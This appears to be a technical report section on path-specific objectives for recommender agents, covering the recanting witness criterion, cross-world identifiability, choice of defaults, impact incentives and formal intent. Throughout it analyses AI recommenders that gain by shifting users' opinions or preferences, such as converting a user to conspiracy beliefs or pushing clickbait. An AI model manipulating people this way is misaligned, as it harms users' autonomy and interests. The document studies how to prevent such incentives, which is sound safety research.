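The recommender's designer permits the paths A→Y and A→W→Y but forbids A→W→O→Y. Reading (W) is a witness because the designer keeps the arrows A→W and W→Y but cuts the path W→O→Y.

There are eight ways to permit or forbid the three paths:

| Permitted paths | Identifiable from experiments? |
|---|---|
| All three | Yes (the total effect) |
| Headline only | Yes |
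| Reading and opinions | Yes |
| None | Yes (always zero) |
| Headline and reading | No |
| Reading only | No |
| Opinions only | No |
| Headline and opinions | No |

An effect is identifiable only if the designer treats the two paths through W the same way. Experiments can therefore show how many clicks come from the headline and how many come from everything that follows from reading. They cannot in general show how the second number divides between reading itself and changed opinions. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes the same situation in a graph with one more arrow, from the action straight to the second mediator. Two of the four path effects in that graph are identifiable individually, and the other two only as a sum.

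Epidemiologists know this problem by another name. For natural direct and indirect effects, according to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014), the criterion requires that the treatment not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate this with a programme of workshops for unemployed people. The workshops may improve mental health by helping people find jobs. They may also raise self-confidence, which affects both the chance of finding a job and mental health. Confidence is then a witness for the effect through employment. Assigning people to workshops at random does not solve the problem, because confidence changes after the assignment. Comparing only people with equal confidence also fails, because it removes the part of the employment effect that begins with a gain in confidence.

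The recommender's designer would avoid this problem in a graph where reading had no effect on opinions and recommendations affected them directly, for instance because users absorbed a headline's slant without opening the article. The designer could then cut A→O and keep everything else, and no variable would need two values.

### Moving the cuts towards the action

The proof starts with two rules that change which arrows are cut without changing the effect:

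- **Moving a cut upstream.** If every arrow out of a variable is cut, restore those arrows and cut every arrow into the variable instead. Either way, the variables after it receive its default value.
- **Dropping a redundant cut.** If every path from the action to the outcome through a cut arrow already has another cut further upstream, restore the arrow. The value it carries is the default value anyway.

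In the painkillers question, the cut begins at K→S, the only arrow out of K, so the first rule moves it to H→K. That is the only arrow out of H, so the cut moves again, to A→H. In the antibiotics question, the cut moves from B→S to P→B and stops there because another arrow out of pneumonia, P→S, is still in use. The recommender's designer starts with cuts at W→O and O→Y. The second rule drops the cut at O→Y, and the cut at W→O cannot move because W→Y is still in use.

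Applying the rules repeatedly always leads to a point where neither applies. Avin and colleagues proved that neither rule creates or removes a witness, and that the process can end in only two ways. If there is no witness, all the remaining cuts are on arrows that leave the action. If there is a witness, some variable that still responds to the new action has both a cut arrow and a kept arrow leading out of it.

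Every identifiable path-specific effect is therefore equal to one in which only arrows leaving the action are cut. A natural direct effect keeps one such arrow and cuts the others, and a natural indirect effect does the reverse. If k arrows leave the action, experiments can distinguish at most 2^k effects, however many paths branch off later. In the AZT graph, there are 16 ways to select from the four paths, and 8 of them give identifiable effects.

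### The missing joint probability

When all the cuts are on arrows leaving the action, each variable directly after the action responds to either a or a′, but not both, so every variable in the calculation takes only one value. With independent noise, the probability of a set of values is then a product with one factor for each variable, and experiments can determine every factor. The painkillers formula is an example.

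With a witness, one of the factors involves two values of the same variable. For the recommender, the distribution of clicks under the designer's restriction is

```
P(Y(a, W(a), O(a′)) = y)
  = Σ_{w,w′,o}  P(Y(a, w, o) = y)
              · P(O(w′) = o)
              · P(W(a) = w, W(a′) = w′)
```

An experiment that sets the recommendation, reading and opinions gives the first factor, and one that sets only reading gives the second. The third is the probability that the same user would have reading level w after the new recommendation and w′ after the default. Showing the two recommendations to different groups of users gives P(W(a) = w) and P(W(a′) = w′) separately, but not the probability that both hold for the same user.

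The formula already relies on the strong assumption that the noise terms of different variables are independent. The missing factor instead concerns how one variable responds to two actions under the same noise. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) notes that a witness therefore prevents identification both under independent noise and in any causal model with weaker assumptions.

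Avin and colleagues show that the missing factor matters in every graph with a witness by reducing the graph to a small one. They prove that restoring some of the remaining cuts never makes an identifiable effect unidentifiable. They can therefore restore every cut except one at the witness, and merge the other variables. This leaves an action, a witness, one intermediate variable and an outcome, which is the recommendation graph without the headline arrow. If the effect in this small graph is unidentifiable, so is the original one. Extra arrows cannot make the effect identifiable, because the functions in a larger model need not depend on them.

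### Two populations that no experiment can tell apart

To complete the proof, Avin and colleagues construct two models that give the same result in every experiment but different values for the effect. In the recommender example, let W be 1 if the user reads the article on offer and 0 otherwise. Reading always changes the user's opinions, so O = W. The user clicks if they have read the article, if their opinions have changed, or if a fair coin lands heads. The headline has no effect of its own.

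The models differ only in which users would read which article:

| Type of user | Share in population 1 | Share in population 2 | Chance of a click with new reading, default opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would read either article | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Would read only the default | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Would read only the new article | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Would read neither | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In both populations, two thirds of users read the default article and one third read the new one. The click rate is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 for the default and 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 for the new article. Experiments that set reading or opinions directly also give identical results, because both models use the same functions for opinions and clicks.

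The last column gives the clicks that count under the designer's restriction. A user who would read only the default article has changed opinions in the default world, which is enough for a click. A user who would read only the new article clicks because of the reading. In population 1 everyone belongs to one of these two types, so the probability of a click is 1. In population 2 it is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. (In the appendix to the technical report, all four rows of the table of joint probabilities have the same label. They should read 00, 01, 10 and 11.)

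Subtracting the default click rate of 5/6 gives a path-specific effect of +1/6 in population 1 and 0 in population 2. The total effect of the new article is −1/6 in both.

An invented third option shows how this could affect an agent's choice. Suppose the site can also offer a crossword, which gets a click with probability 0.9 whatever the user has read and whatever their opinions are. The scores under the path-specific objective, leaving out the constant for the default, are then:

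| Option | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Default article | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| New article | 1 | 0.83 |
| Crossword | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best choice | New article | Crossword |

The designer has specified the objective completely, but even if the site ran every possible experiment on its users, nobody could say which option is best.

The two reading rates measured in the experiments still limit the share of users who would read neither article to between 0 and 1/3, so the new article's score must lie between 5/6 and 1. If the crossword got clicks only 80% of the time, the new article would be at least as good as the other options in both populations, and the designer would not need to know more. The range shrinks as either reading rate approaches 0 or 1. For instance, if everybody read the new article, the missing joint probability would equal the reading rate for the default.

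A designer can get a definite answer by drawing opinions at random from their distribution under the default, as with a policy baseline. Two thirds of the drawn opinions would be changed ones, whether or not the user would read the new article, so that article scores 8/9, or about 0.89. The agent would then choose the crossword in both populations. In population 1, the crossword does not have the largest path-specific effect, but the agent still has no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

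### Experiments that show different actions to different mechanisms

The theorem concerns ordinary experiments, which set a variable to one value for everything that depends on it. Some experiments can set different values for different dependents. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, describe auditors who suspect that an automated system for issuing speeding tickets is biased against certain car colours. Colour might affect tickets directly or through how fast people drive. The auditors let a blue car drive past the camera, then edit the footage to make the car red before the system processes it. The system's decision shows whether it would ticket a red car driven as a blue one would be, which is a nested counterfactual.

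This is a counterexample to Steen and Vansteelandt's claim that no data ever carry information about such outcomes. It works because the auditors can change the colour that reaches the ticketing system without changing the colour that other drivers saw. A news site might do something similar by putting one article's headline above another's text.

These experiments actually make the cuts that are otherwise only hypothetical in a path-specific effect, but they still cannot measure the effect when there is a witness. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that each unit, such as a driver or a user, can go through a given causal mechanism only once. They prove that even an experimenter who can set every input of every mechanism separately cannot sample a counterfactual whose calculation involves the same variable under two different conditions. The site can show a user one headline and another text,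 but it cannot observe how much that user reads after each of two recommendations.

*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that if no experiment of this kind could sample a counterfactual even in principle, then no combination of the distributions that such experiments can sample will identify it, unless the analyst assumes something about the form of the functions. The two populations of readers are an example. They differ only in how each user's reading would respond to two recommendations, and an experiment can reveal only one of those responses per user.

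### Decisions over several time steps

In the decision process of Farquhar and colleagues, let the robust state S be users' loyalty to the site and the delicate state Z their preferences. With a single time step, the designer has no difficulty. Today's recommendation A_0 affects loyalty S_1 and preferences Z_1, and both affect the reward. The only arrow to cut is A_0→Z_1, which leaves the action. Given the current state, the expected reward is

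```
Σ_{s,z}  E[R(s, z)] · P(S_1(a) = s) · P(Z_1(a′) = z)
```

and experiments can supply each term.

Adding a second step makes loyalty a witness. Loyalty today affects loyalty tomorrow, S_2, which the designer permits. It also affects tomorrow's preferences, Z_2, along an arrow that the designer has to cut. Tomorrow's reward depends on both S_2 and Z_2, so to calculate it, the designer would need to know how loyal the same user would be both after the new recommendation and after the default.

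Farquhar and colleagues therefore conclude that experiments cannot identify the effects their objective uses, except for one-step effects, and they give S_1 as an example of a witness. When they restate the theorem, they accidentally reverse its condition, saying that an effect is unidentifiable when there is no witness. Their conclusion follows from the theorem as originally stated.

Removing the arrow from loyalty to preferences would not solve the problem. The agent observes loyalty before it chooses its next recommendation, A_1, which affects both tomorrow's loyalty and tomorrow's preferences. S_1 would therefore still be a witness, through the agent's later behaviour.

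The designer could instead cut only the arrow A_0→Z_1 and leave the later ones in place. Every cut arrow would then start at the action, so experiments could determine the objective. But the agent would again get credit for shifting users' preferences by making them more loyal, which the original restriction was meant to prevent. Methods that impute the delicate state avoid this difficulty by replacing the user's own counterfactual preferences with a value from a model or an assumption. This changes the objective, but it gives a definite score and still removes the incentive. The score may differ from the exact path-specific effect, which experiments cannot determine without further assumptions.

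The same obstacle arises when an effect passes through other decision-makers. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it, and asks how much of one recommendation's effect comes about through the clinician's later responses. The paper's definition of this effect compares three worlds, the third of which combines the other two. In it, all the AI's recommendations are as they would be under the reference recommendation, while the clinician acts as they would have after the alternative. The paper uses the recanting witness criterion to prove that this effect is unidentifiable, even with experimental data, whenever the outcome lies more than one time step after the recommendation.

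### Models in which the effect can be recovered

Avin and colleagues point out that in linear models a path-specific effect can be identified even when there is a witness. In a linear model, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Suppose that

```
W = αA + ε_W
O = βW + ε_O
Y = γA + δW + θO + ε_Y
```

The effect of an arrow is its weight, and the effect of a path is the product of the weights along it. The designer's restriction keeps the headline path, with effect γ, and the reading path, with effect αδ, so the path-specific effect is (γ + αδ)(a − a′). Experiments can measure all three weights. The path-specific effect does not depend on the joint distribution of W(a) and W(a′), because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each term.

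This explanation also shows that full linearity is unnecessary. Let m(w, w′) be the click rate under the new recommendation when reading is set to w but opinions are those that follow from reading w′. Experiments can measure m. If W is either 0 or 1, the joint distribution affects the average score only through the share of users who would read both articles, multiplied by

```
κ = m(1,1) − m(1,0) − m(0,1) + m(0,0)
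```

This interaction term is zero if reading adds the same number of clicks regardless of the user's opinions. In the two populations above, m(0,0) is 1/2 and the other three values are 1, so κ = −1/2. The score is 1 minus half the share of users who would read both articles, so it is 1 in population 1 and 5/6 in population 2.

The user in the report's first table had weekly clicks of A + W + O + 3·A·O. The interaction in this function is between the recommendation and opinions, and it is harmless because the recommendation is known. Reading and opinions do not interact, so κ is zero, and in a population of users with this click function, experiments would determine the average path-specific effect despite the witness. A designer can therefore check whether the missing probability matters for the average effect. If the designer cares about the spread of clicks across users, the joint distribution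 can matter even when κ is zero.

Analysts who infer path effects from regression coefficients rely on the linear exception, whether or not they say so. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) distinguishes effects in models with functions of any form, which the witness criterion concerns, from regression coefficients in linear models, which are identified under different assumptions.

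Other exceptions restrict how the witness itself responds to the action. If its noise is added to a function of the action, so that W = h(A) + ε_W, then subtracting h(a) from a user's observed value of W gives that user's noise. Adding h(a′) then gives the value W would have had for the same user under the default. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) discusses reusing a residual in this way to predict physical systems, and lists multiplicative faults among the cases where the method can fail. The additive form might suit the number of minutes a user spends reading, if the recommendation changes everyone's time by the same amount. It cannot describe a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a user opens an article, unless the recommendation fully determines the outcome.

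Triantafyllou and colleagues use a weaker condition, noise monotonicity. The analyst orders the possible values of each variable and assumes that more noise never moves the variable down that order, whatever values its causes take. Here, this means that anyone who would read the less popular article would also read the more popular one. Nobody then reads only the new article, so population 2 is the only possibility, the new article scores 5/6, and the crossword wins.

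The data cannot confirm the choice of ordering. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that for any decision process and any ordering of the values, some noise-monotonic model reproduces the observed distribution exactly. Observations alone can therefore never refute the assumption of noise monotonicity, and different orderings can give different effects. In a simulated task where six agents move through a network, they estimated effects using incorrect orderings of the moves "up", "straight" and "down". Some led to large errors, although exactly reversing the correct ordering caused relatively little error. Unlike the amount of reading, the topic a user chooses to read about has no natural order.

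## Constructed cases in which the objective misses what its designer meant

A designer who knew every function in the structural causal model and the distribution of all the noise could calculate any path-specific effect, even one with a recanting witness. That designer would still have to choose a default action and a set of variables, and the agent's behaviour can depend on both. An agent may also change a reader's opinions without any incentive to.

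### Opposite verdicts from two defaults

Suppose a site can show a reader a gardening column (A = 0) or a crime report (A = 1). The crime report makes this reader worried about crime (O = 1), while the gardening column leaves them calm (O = 0). The reader's weekly clicks are

```
Y = 4 − A − 2·O + 4·A·O
```

| | Calm reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening column | 4 | 2 |
| Crime report | 3 | 5 |

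The designer forbids the path through the reader's opinions. If the gardening column is the default, the designer scores both articles for a calm reader, and the column wins by 4 clicks to 3. If the crime report is the default, the designer scores them for a worried reader, and the report wins by 5 to 2. In the earlier example of the partisan article, the wrong choice came from a factual mistake about what the reader would have thought. Here the opinions assumed for the reader are correct in both cases, and whichever article is the default scores higher.

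The interaction term causes the reversal. Switching from the column to the report adds −1 + 4·O clicks, which is a loss for a calm reader and a gain for a worried one. Without the interaction, the switch would lose one click whatever the reader thought, and the default would not affect the agent's choice. The default also has no effect on the choice whenever the expected reward is a sum of two parts, one depending only on the action's permitted effects and the other only on the delicate state, because changing the default then raises or lowers every action's score by the same amount.

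Even with an interaction, a dispute about which default to use may not change which article the objective favors. If the default leaves a share q of readers worried, the objective favors the crime report when q is above 1/4. It favors the gardening column whether the default is a human editor who leaves 5% of readers worried or a list of articles in date order that leaves 15% worried. With a default that leaves 40% worried, it favors the crime report.

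When plausible defaults lead to different results, the designer needs a reason to choose one. Inaction is an obvious default to consider. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, measure an AI's influence against a policy that always does nothing, though they acknowledge that such a policy can be hard to specify in practice. A recommender, for example, has no clear way of doing nothing. The site could show a blank page, list articles by date, or shut down and lose its readers to a competitor, and readers might end up with different opinions in each case. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, imagines showing the user "inert" posts that leave preferences unchanged. This gives the default a clear meaning, but finding such posts requires knowing what changes people's preferences.

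The reader's present opinions are another candidate, but they can be a bad one. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates each exposure at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he believes the theories. If the AI doesn't expose him to them, he returns to his natural state at the next step.

Suppose Bob is already a believer when the AI starts work. If the designer holds his present views fixed, the best policy is to keep exposing him, and to convert him again if he recovers. If the default is inaction, each exposure from the second step on counts as −100, so the AI should stop exposing him.

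Most people would prefer the second verdict, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same states and numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, one could replace the conspiracy theories with exercise, which Bob hates until he gets used to it.

To choose a trusted default, such as a human editor's selection, the designer must judge the process that produces it. The designer doesn't have to decide how worried readers ought to be about crime, but does have to accept whatever level of worry the editor's choices produce. The restriction therefore still requires a value judgement, though a weaker one than rewarding correct opinions would.

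A designer could also avoid choosing a default by requiring an action to do best under every plausible one. Neither article passes this test in the example. Carroll and colleagues examine a similarly cautious rule, under which an AI may adopt a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. For Bob, only inaction satisfies the rule.

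### Leaving the witness out of the graph

The recommender's designer cannot measure the effect of the restriction because reading, W, is a recanting witness. Drawing the graph without W might seem to solve this, because the remaining arrows would be A→O, A→Y and O→Y, the only cut would be at A→O, and no variable would need two values.

But the reader still reads. Substituting the function for W into the other two gives

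```
O = f_O(f_W(A, ε_W), ε_O)
Y = f_Y(A, f_W(A, ε_W), O, ε_Y)
```

Both functions now contain ε_W, the noise that determines how this user responds to a recommendation. This makes ε_W a hidden common cause of opinions and clicks, so the smaller model violates the requirement of independent noise. The effect has the same value as before, because leaving a variable out of the graph does not change how anybody behaves. But the formula for graphs without a witness now appears to apply when it does not.

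The two populations from the previous section show the size of the error. In each, two thirds of users read the default article and one third read the new one. The new article's true click rate under the designer's restriction is 1 in population 1 and 5/6 in population 2. The formula for the smaller graph gives

```
P(click) = Σ_o P(Y(a, o) = 1) · P(O(a′) = o)
         = 1 × 2/3  +  2/3 × 1/3
         = 8/9
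```

in both populations, and it is wrong in both. It would be right only if a user's response to one article were independent of their response to the other.

If the site could set opinions directly, it could detect the problem without measuring reading. Among users who see the new article and whose opinions remain unchanged, half click, because none of them has read it and non-readers click with probability one half. If the site instead held everyone's opinions unchanged, two thirds would click, because the group would include people who had read the article. The two rates would be equal if the noise were independent, so the difference shows that there is a hidden common cause, although it does not give the missing joint probability.

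Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, object to the recanting witness criterion because of examples like this one. Their graph matches the recommendation graph with the headline arrow removed. They say the effect along the direct path is identifiable when the witness is left out, but the corresponding effect is not identifiable when the witness is included. An extra observation therefore appears to destroy identifiability, which contradicts the intuition that more information is better.

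The objection fails because Gong and Zhu drop the witness from the graph without adding the hidden common cause that dropping it creates. Once that cause is added, the effect is not identifiable in the smaller graph either, so observing the witness takes away no information. It only shows that the assumption of no hidden common cause was false. If the witness had no noise of its own, leaving it out would do no harm, but the effect would then also be identifiable with the witness in the graph, because each action would determine the witness's value.

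### An alternative definition with fresh noise

Gong and Zhu also propose a different kind of path effect, which experiments can identify even when there is a witness. They run the ordinary model to get values for all the variables. They then recalculate the variables along the chosen path, using the new action and a fresh, independent draw of the noise. Inputs that arrive from outside the path keep their ordinary values. In the recommender example, with the default article as the ordinary action, the result for the path A→W→Y is

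```
P(Y^π = y) = Σ_{w,w′,o}  P(Y = y | w, o)
                       · P(W = w | a)
                       · P(W = w′ | a′) · P(O = o | w′)
```

The formula replaces the joint probability, which no experiment could measure, with a product of two measurable probabilities. It gives 8/9 for either population, as the graph without W did. This time 8/9 is correct, but for a different quantity, an interventional analogue of the path-specific effect that combines one person's opinions with the reading habits of another person chosen at random.

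Because of the fresh noise, an action that changes nothing can have a nonzero effect when compared with actual clicks. If the site sends the default article itself along the path, the recalculated reading is independent of the user's opinions, and the click rate is 1 − 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 17/18. The actual click rate for the default article is 5/6, so the effect is +1/9.

This can also change which option wins. The new article's 8/9 is higher than the default article's actual rate of 5/6, but lower than the 17/18 the default article gets when the site scores it the same way. The earlier comparison used the actual rate for the default, and a crossword with a click rate of 0.9 beat both articles. If the site draws opinions at random for all three options, the default article wins. A designer who uses an interventional analogue should therefore score every action, including the default, by the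 same method.

### Beliefs and preferences

Some restrictions require separating effects that may not be separable. Suppose an article on a site informs readers that a local factory is polluting the river, and readers who learn this come to want stricter rules. The designer permits the site to inform readers but forbids it to change their preferences. The score is then the number of clicks the site would get from a reader who knows about the pollution but wants what they wanted before.

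Some readers, perhaps among the factory's employees, might learn about the pollution and still not want stricter rules, but they would be as unusual as the artist in Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game. Suppose instead that only the people who learn about the pollution want stricter rules, and that all of them do. Then the functions Y = 4B, Y = 4P and Y = 2B + 2P all fit every possible observation, but under the restriction they score the article at 4, 0 and 2 clicks respectively. If the preference follows from the belief by definition, no intervention could change one without the other. A complete model might still contain a number for an informed reader with the old preference, even though no such reader could exist.

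The difficulty remains even when the designer knows how everything works, because a state of mind can be divided into variables in more than one way. Let D = P − B be the part of the preference P that goes beyond what the belief B warrants. In this example D is always 0. Suppose clicks are Y = 2P. If the designer holds P at its default, the article scores 0. If the designer instead holds D at its default, the same article scores 2 with the same reader and the same clicks, because the preference still follows the belief.

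A designer who objects to manipulation but not to persuasion by facts probably has something like D in mind. Using D requires a standard for how much a given belief should change a person's preferences, which depends on what counts as good reasoning as well as on causes. Carroll and colleagues avoid the division by putting preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how a person evaluates what the AI does. A designer who then forbids influence on the cognitive state also forbids the site from telling people anything relevant. The designer must also decide where the cognitive state ends and the outside world begins.

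### Side effects of pursuing permitted clicks

Even if the designer has found a good default and good variables, and the agent has no incentive to change opinions, its choices may still change them in a consistent direction. Carey gives the example of a recommender whose most persuasive videos are also the ones that users would most like to click on given their original preferences. An agent that maximises clicks from the original preferences will choose those videos.

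Armstrong and Gorman's objection in *Counterfactual control incentives* can be put in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If an action's permitted score carries information about its effect on opinions, an agent that learns to pick high scores can act as if it were manipulating opinions on purpose. Carey and colleagues had similarly warned in their own paper that the lack of an incentive means little in practice if other variables act as proxies for the one the designer wants to protect.

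A simple calculation shows how large such a side effect can be. Suppose each article has a permitted score and a persuasive effect, both follow a bell curve across articles, and the correlation between them is 0.3. An agent picks the article with the highest score:

| Articles to choose from | Average persuasive effect of the article with the highest score | Average persuasive effect of the most persuasive article |
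|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 3.24 |

The figures are in standard deviations above the average article. The agent gets 30% of the persuasion a deliberate manipulator would get, whatever the number of articles, because this ratio equals the correlation. A larger library increases persuasion even though the agent is indifferent to persuasion. With a perfect correlation, the agent and the manipulator would always choose the same article.

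The two agents would still behave differently in other situations. If an editor offered to make an article more persuasive but slightly less appealing, the manipulator would accept and the agent with the path-specific objective would refuse. The second agent also would not look for new ways to persuade people when the old ones stopped working. That is a real safety benefit, but it does not help a reader whose opinions the popular articles have already changed, which is why Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate state to be stable.

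### Impact incentives

Carey defines an impact incentive to cover both deliberate influence and side effects. The designer picks a baseline policy, a way of measuring distance between values of a variable, and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on the variable if, under every optimal policy, its expected distance from the value it would have under the baseline exceeds the threshold.

In this version of the example with the gardening column and the crime report, the baseline is the column. An agent rewarded for actual clicks shows the crime report, which gets 5 clicks to the column's 4, and the reader becomes worried. This agent has both an instrumental control incentive and an impact incentive on the reader's opinions. An agent with a path-specific objective whose default is the crime report also shows the report and worries the reader, but it has only the impact incentive. If the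 crime report were also the baseline, the impact incentive would vanish, so impact incentives, the broader concept, are no less sensitive to the choice of reference policy.

The graphical test is correspondingly broad. An impact incentive on a variable is possible if and only if the decision can affect both that variable and some utility node, even along separate paths. If the decision cannot affect the variable, every policy leaves it the same. If the decision cannot affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy need not change the variable. If the decision can affect both, one can build a model in which the variable and the utility both copy the decision. The optimal decision is then 1, which gives the variable a different value than a baseline of 0 does.

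Under a path-specific objective, the real recommendation still affects both readers' opinions and the permitted part of the score. Any recommender that can influence its readers and gain from its choice may therefore still have an impact incentive.

An impact measure addresses side effects directly. The agent in the example shows the gardening column if the penalty for worrying the reader is more than one click. However, the penalty creates a new path from the decision through the reader's opinions to the agent's reward, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive to keep those opinions near the baseline. Carey considers this appropriate when the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants the system to defend it. For example, a site's operators might want its recommender to suppress content from political activists who are drawing users into extremism. A path-specific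 objective fits better when users should be free to discover new interests and change their minds.

Measuring the distance for each person raises the same cross-world problem as a path-specific effect. Carey notes that the designer can avoid this problem by comparing the distributions of opinions under the two policies, both of which experiments can measure. But this comparison can miss large changes. Suppose half of a group of undecided readers would move left under the baseline policy and the other half would move right. If the recommender sends each half the opposite way, every reader ends up with a different opinion than under the baseline, but the distribution is the same.

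### Reward influence incentives

Carroll and colleagues use a different definition, which they note is broader than the definitions based on causal influence diagrams. They use the term "natural evolution" for how a person's reward function would develop under the inaction policy. A policy influences the person if it changes the probability distribution over the ways the reward function could develop, compared with its natural evolution. Any change counts, however small. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every optimal policy influences the person in this sense.

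The difference matters in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, but left alone he would never pursue it. His AI assistant could get him to become one, but he would then come to dislike it and rate his life at −10 per time step. If the designer evaluates everything by the wishes Derek would have had without the AI, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one. Every optimal policy therefore causes his change of heart, even though the AI gains nothing from it.

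Carroll and colleagues call this objective "natural shifts reward" and list the work of Farquhar and colleagues among similar approaches, but the match is not exact. In the natural shifts objective, the designer uses Derek's natural wishes in place of his actual ones only to evaluate outcomes. His actual state of mind still affects what he does, so the AI gets credit for motivating him to write. A path-specific objective that treats his whole state of mind as delicate also uses his natural motivation to predict his behaviour. An unmotivated Derek would not write, so the AI gets no credit for a pep talk. It would still get credit for making him a poet by outside means, such as arranging a job that requires him to write poems, and he would end up just as unhappy.

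In Bob's case, by contrast, removing the incentive is enough. An AI that maximises his ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one, so conversion yields a net gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for simple problems where the AI can cause one irreversible change to a person's reward function, that a long enough planning horizon always creates an influence incentive if the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it. But if Bob starts in his natural state and the designer scores every exposure by his natural views, each one counts as −100, so the AI leaves him alone.

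Shortening the planning horizon is not a reliable substitute. A recommender that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which raises engagement now and damages trust later. A longer horizon would let it account for the lost trust.

The argument for the broader definition is that people care about what happens to them, whether or not a machine had an incentive to cause it. But a designer can seldom eliminate influence in this sense without making the system useless. When Carroll and colleagues require a policy to leave the natural evolution unchanged, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of their examples. They also point out that influence may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The narrower concept of an instrumental control incentive suits a designer who wants to stop an agent from searching for ways to change people, but it cannot replace a check on how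 much people actually change.

### Intention

Formal accounts of intention draw a similar line between an agent's reasons and its side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention by asking whether the agent would have been willing to choose something else if a certain outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Carey calls this additive intent, because the test gives the alternative policy something it lacks. He adds a subtractive version, which takes the outcome away from the policy the agent actually chose. Let π* be the chosen policy and π′ a worse alternative. There is intent to influence the variables in a set Z if Z is a smallest set for which

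```
additive:     E[U under π′, with Z as it would be under π*]  ≥  E[U under π*]
subtractive:  E[U under π*, with Z as it would be under π′]  ≤  E[U under π′]
```

The additive and subtractive tests for intent can disagree. The agent rewarded for actual clicks shows the crime report and gets 5 clicks, while the gardening column would have got 4. The additive test supposes that the reader would be worried in any case. The column would then get only 2 clicks, so the agent would still prefer the crime report, and there is no additive intent to worry the reader. The subtractive test supposes that the crime report left the reader calm. The report would then get only 3 clicks, so the agent would have shown the column instead, and there is subtractive intent. Many people would regard the agent's change of choice in this second case as evidence of intent.

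Subtractive intent is closer to an instrumental control incentive, since both start from the optimal policy and replace the variable with its value under an alternative. But subtractive intent requires a loss large enough to remove the advantage over the alternative, while any change in expected utility is enough for a control incentive. Both kinds of intent also concern the model that represents the agent's beliefs, which may differ from reality.

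Carey proves that the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive also applies to both kinds of intent, so a path-specific objective rules out both, whatever the default. This includes the agent whose default is the crime report. That agent shows the same article as the click-maximiser and worries the reader just as much, though its lack of intent may matter for blame.

The conclusion also depends on which part of the system the designer treats as the agent. Carey's example is a program that uses Q-learning and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is the actual reward, it can have an incentive to influence the next state of the world. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, its influence on the next state is a side effect, because the prediction depends only on the current state and the action. The program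 behaves identically under both descriptions, and its influence may be just as finely tuned to the reward when it is classed as a side effect.

A recommender that picks the article with the most predicted clicks could pass the graphical test in the same misleading way. If its engineers fitted the predictions to clicks that followed real changes of opinion, articles that gain clicks by shifting opinions would still get high scores. The designer has to apply the restriction both to the signal that trains the predictions and to the step that picks an article.

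## What randomised experiments can measure along one pathway

To measure Y(a, O(a′)) directly, a site would need a crossover trial without carryover effects, which tests the same user under both actions. That may be feasible for a drug that wears off quickly, but a user can't undo having read an article. An ordinary trial gives each user only one recommendation, so it shows how one group's opinions respond to a′ and how another group's clicks respond to a. The analyst needs a further assumption to combine the two.

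### The cross-world assumption

In the simplest case there is no recanting witness. An action A affects a mediator M and an outcome Y, and M also affects Y. The usual way to combine the two groups is the mediation formula:

```
P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ_m P(Y(a, m) = y) · P(M(a′) = m)
```

The formula is correct if Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), which is called the cross-world independence assumption. Under this assumption, knowing how a person's mediator would respond to the default doesn't help predict how their outcome would respond to the new action at a fixed level of the mediator. The single-world counterpart is that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a), with the same action in both places.

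Experimenters can check the single-world assumption by randomising both the action and the mediator, then comparing the outcomes with those of people who reached the same mediator level on their own after the same action. If the outcomes differ, the mediator and the outcome have a hidden common cause. Experimenters cannot check the cross-world assumption this way, because they never observe the same person under both actions.

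Two causal models differ in whether they assume independence across worlds. Pearl's model (NPSEM-IE) requires independent noise terms, which imply independence both within and across worlds. The model of the epidemiologist James Robins (FFRCISTG) assumes independence only within a world. The same graph can represent either model.

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which only Robins's model holds. Knee replacement may improve older people's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster. Suppose a gene wears down natural knee joints and also causes bad scars after surgery. The gene slows walking only in people who don't have the surgery, because it can't affect an artificial joint, and it lowers quality of life through scarring only in people who do. It therefore never has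 both effects under the same action.

In an invented example, half the patients carry the gene. Without surgery, carriers walk slowly and the others walk normally. After surgery, walking speed depends on a coin flip, and patients have a good quality of life if they walk normally and have no scars. If patients had surgery but walked as they would have without it, 50% would have a good quality of life, because non-carriers would walk normally and have no scars, while carriers would walk slowly. The mediation formula gives 25%. It multiplies the 50% who would walk normally without surgery by the 50% who would have a good quality of life if everyone had surgery and walked normally. This treats the two groups as unrelated, a mistake that no trial of surgery and walking speed would reveal.

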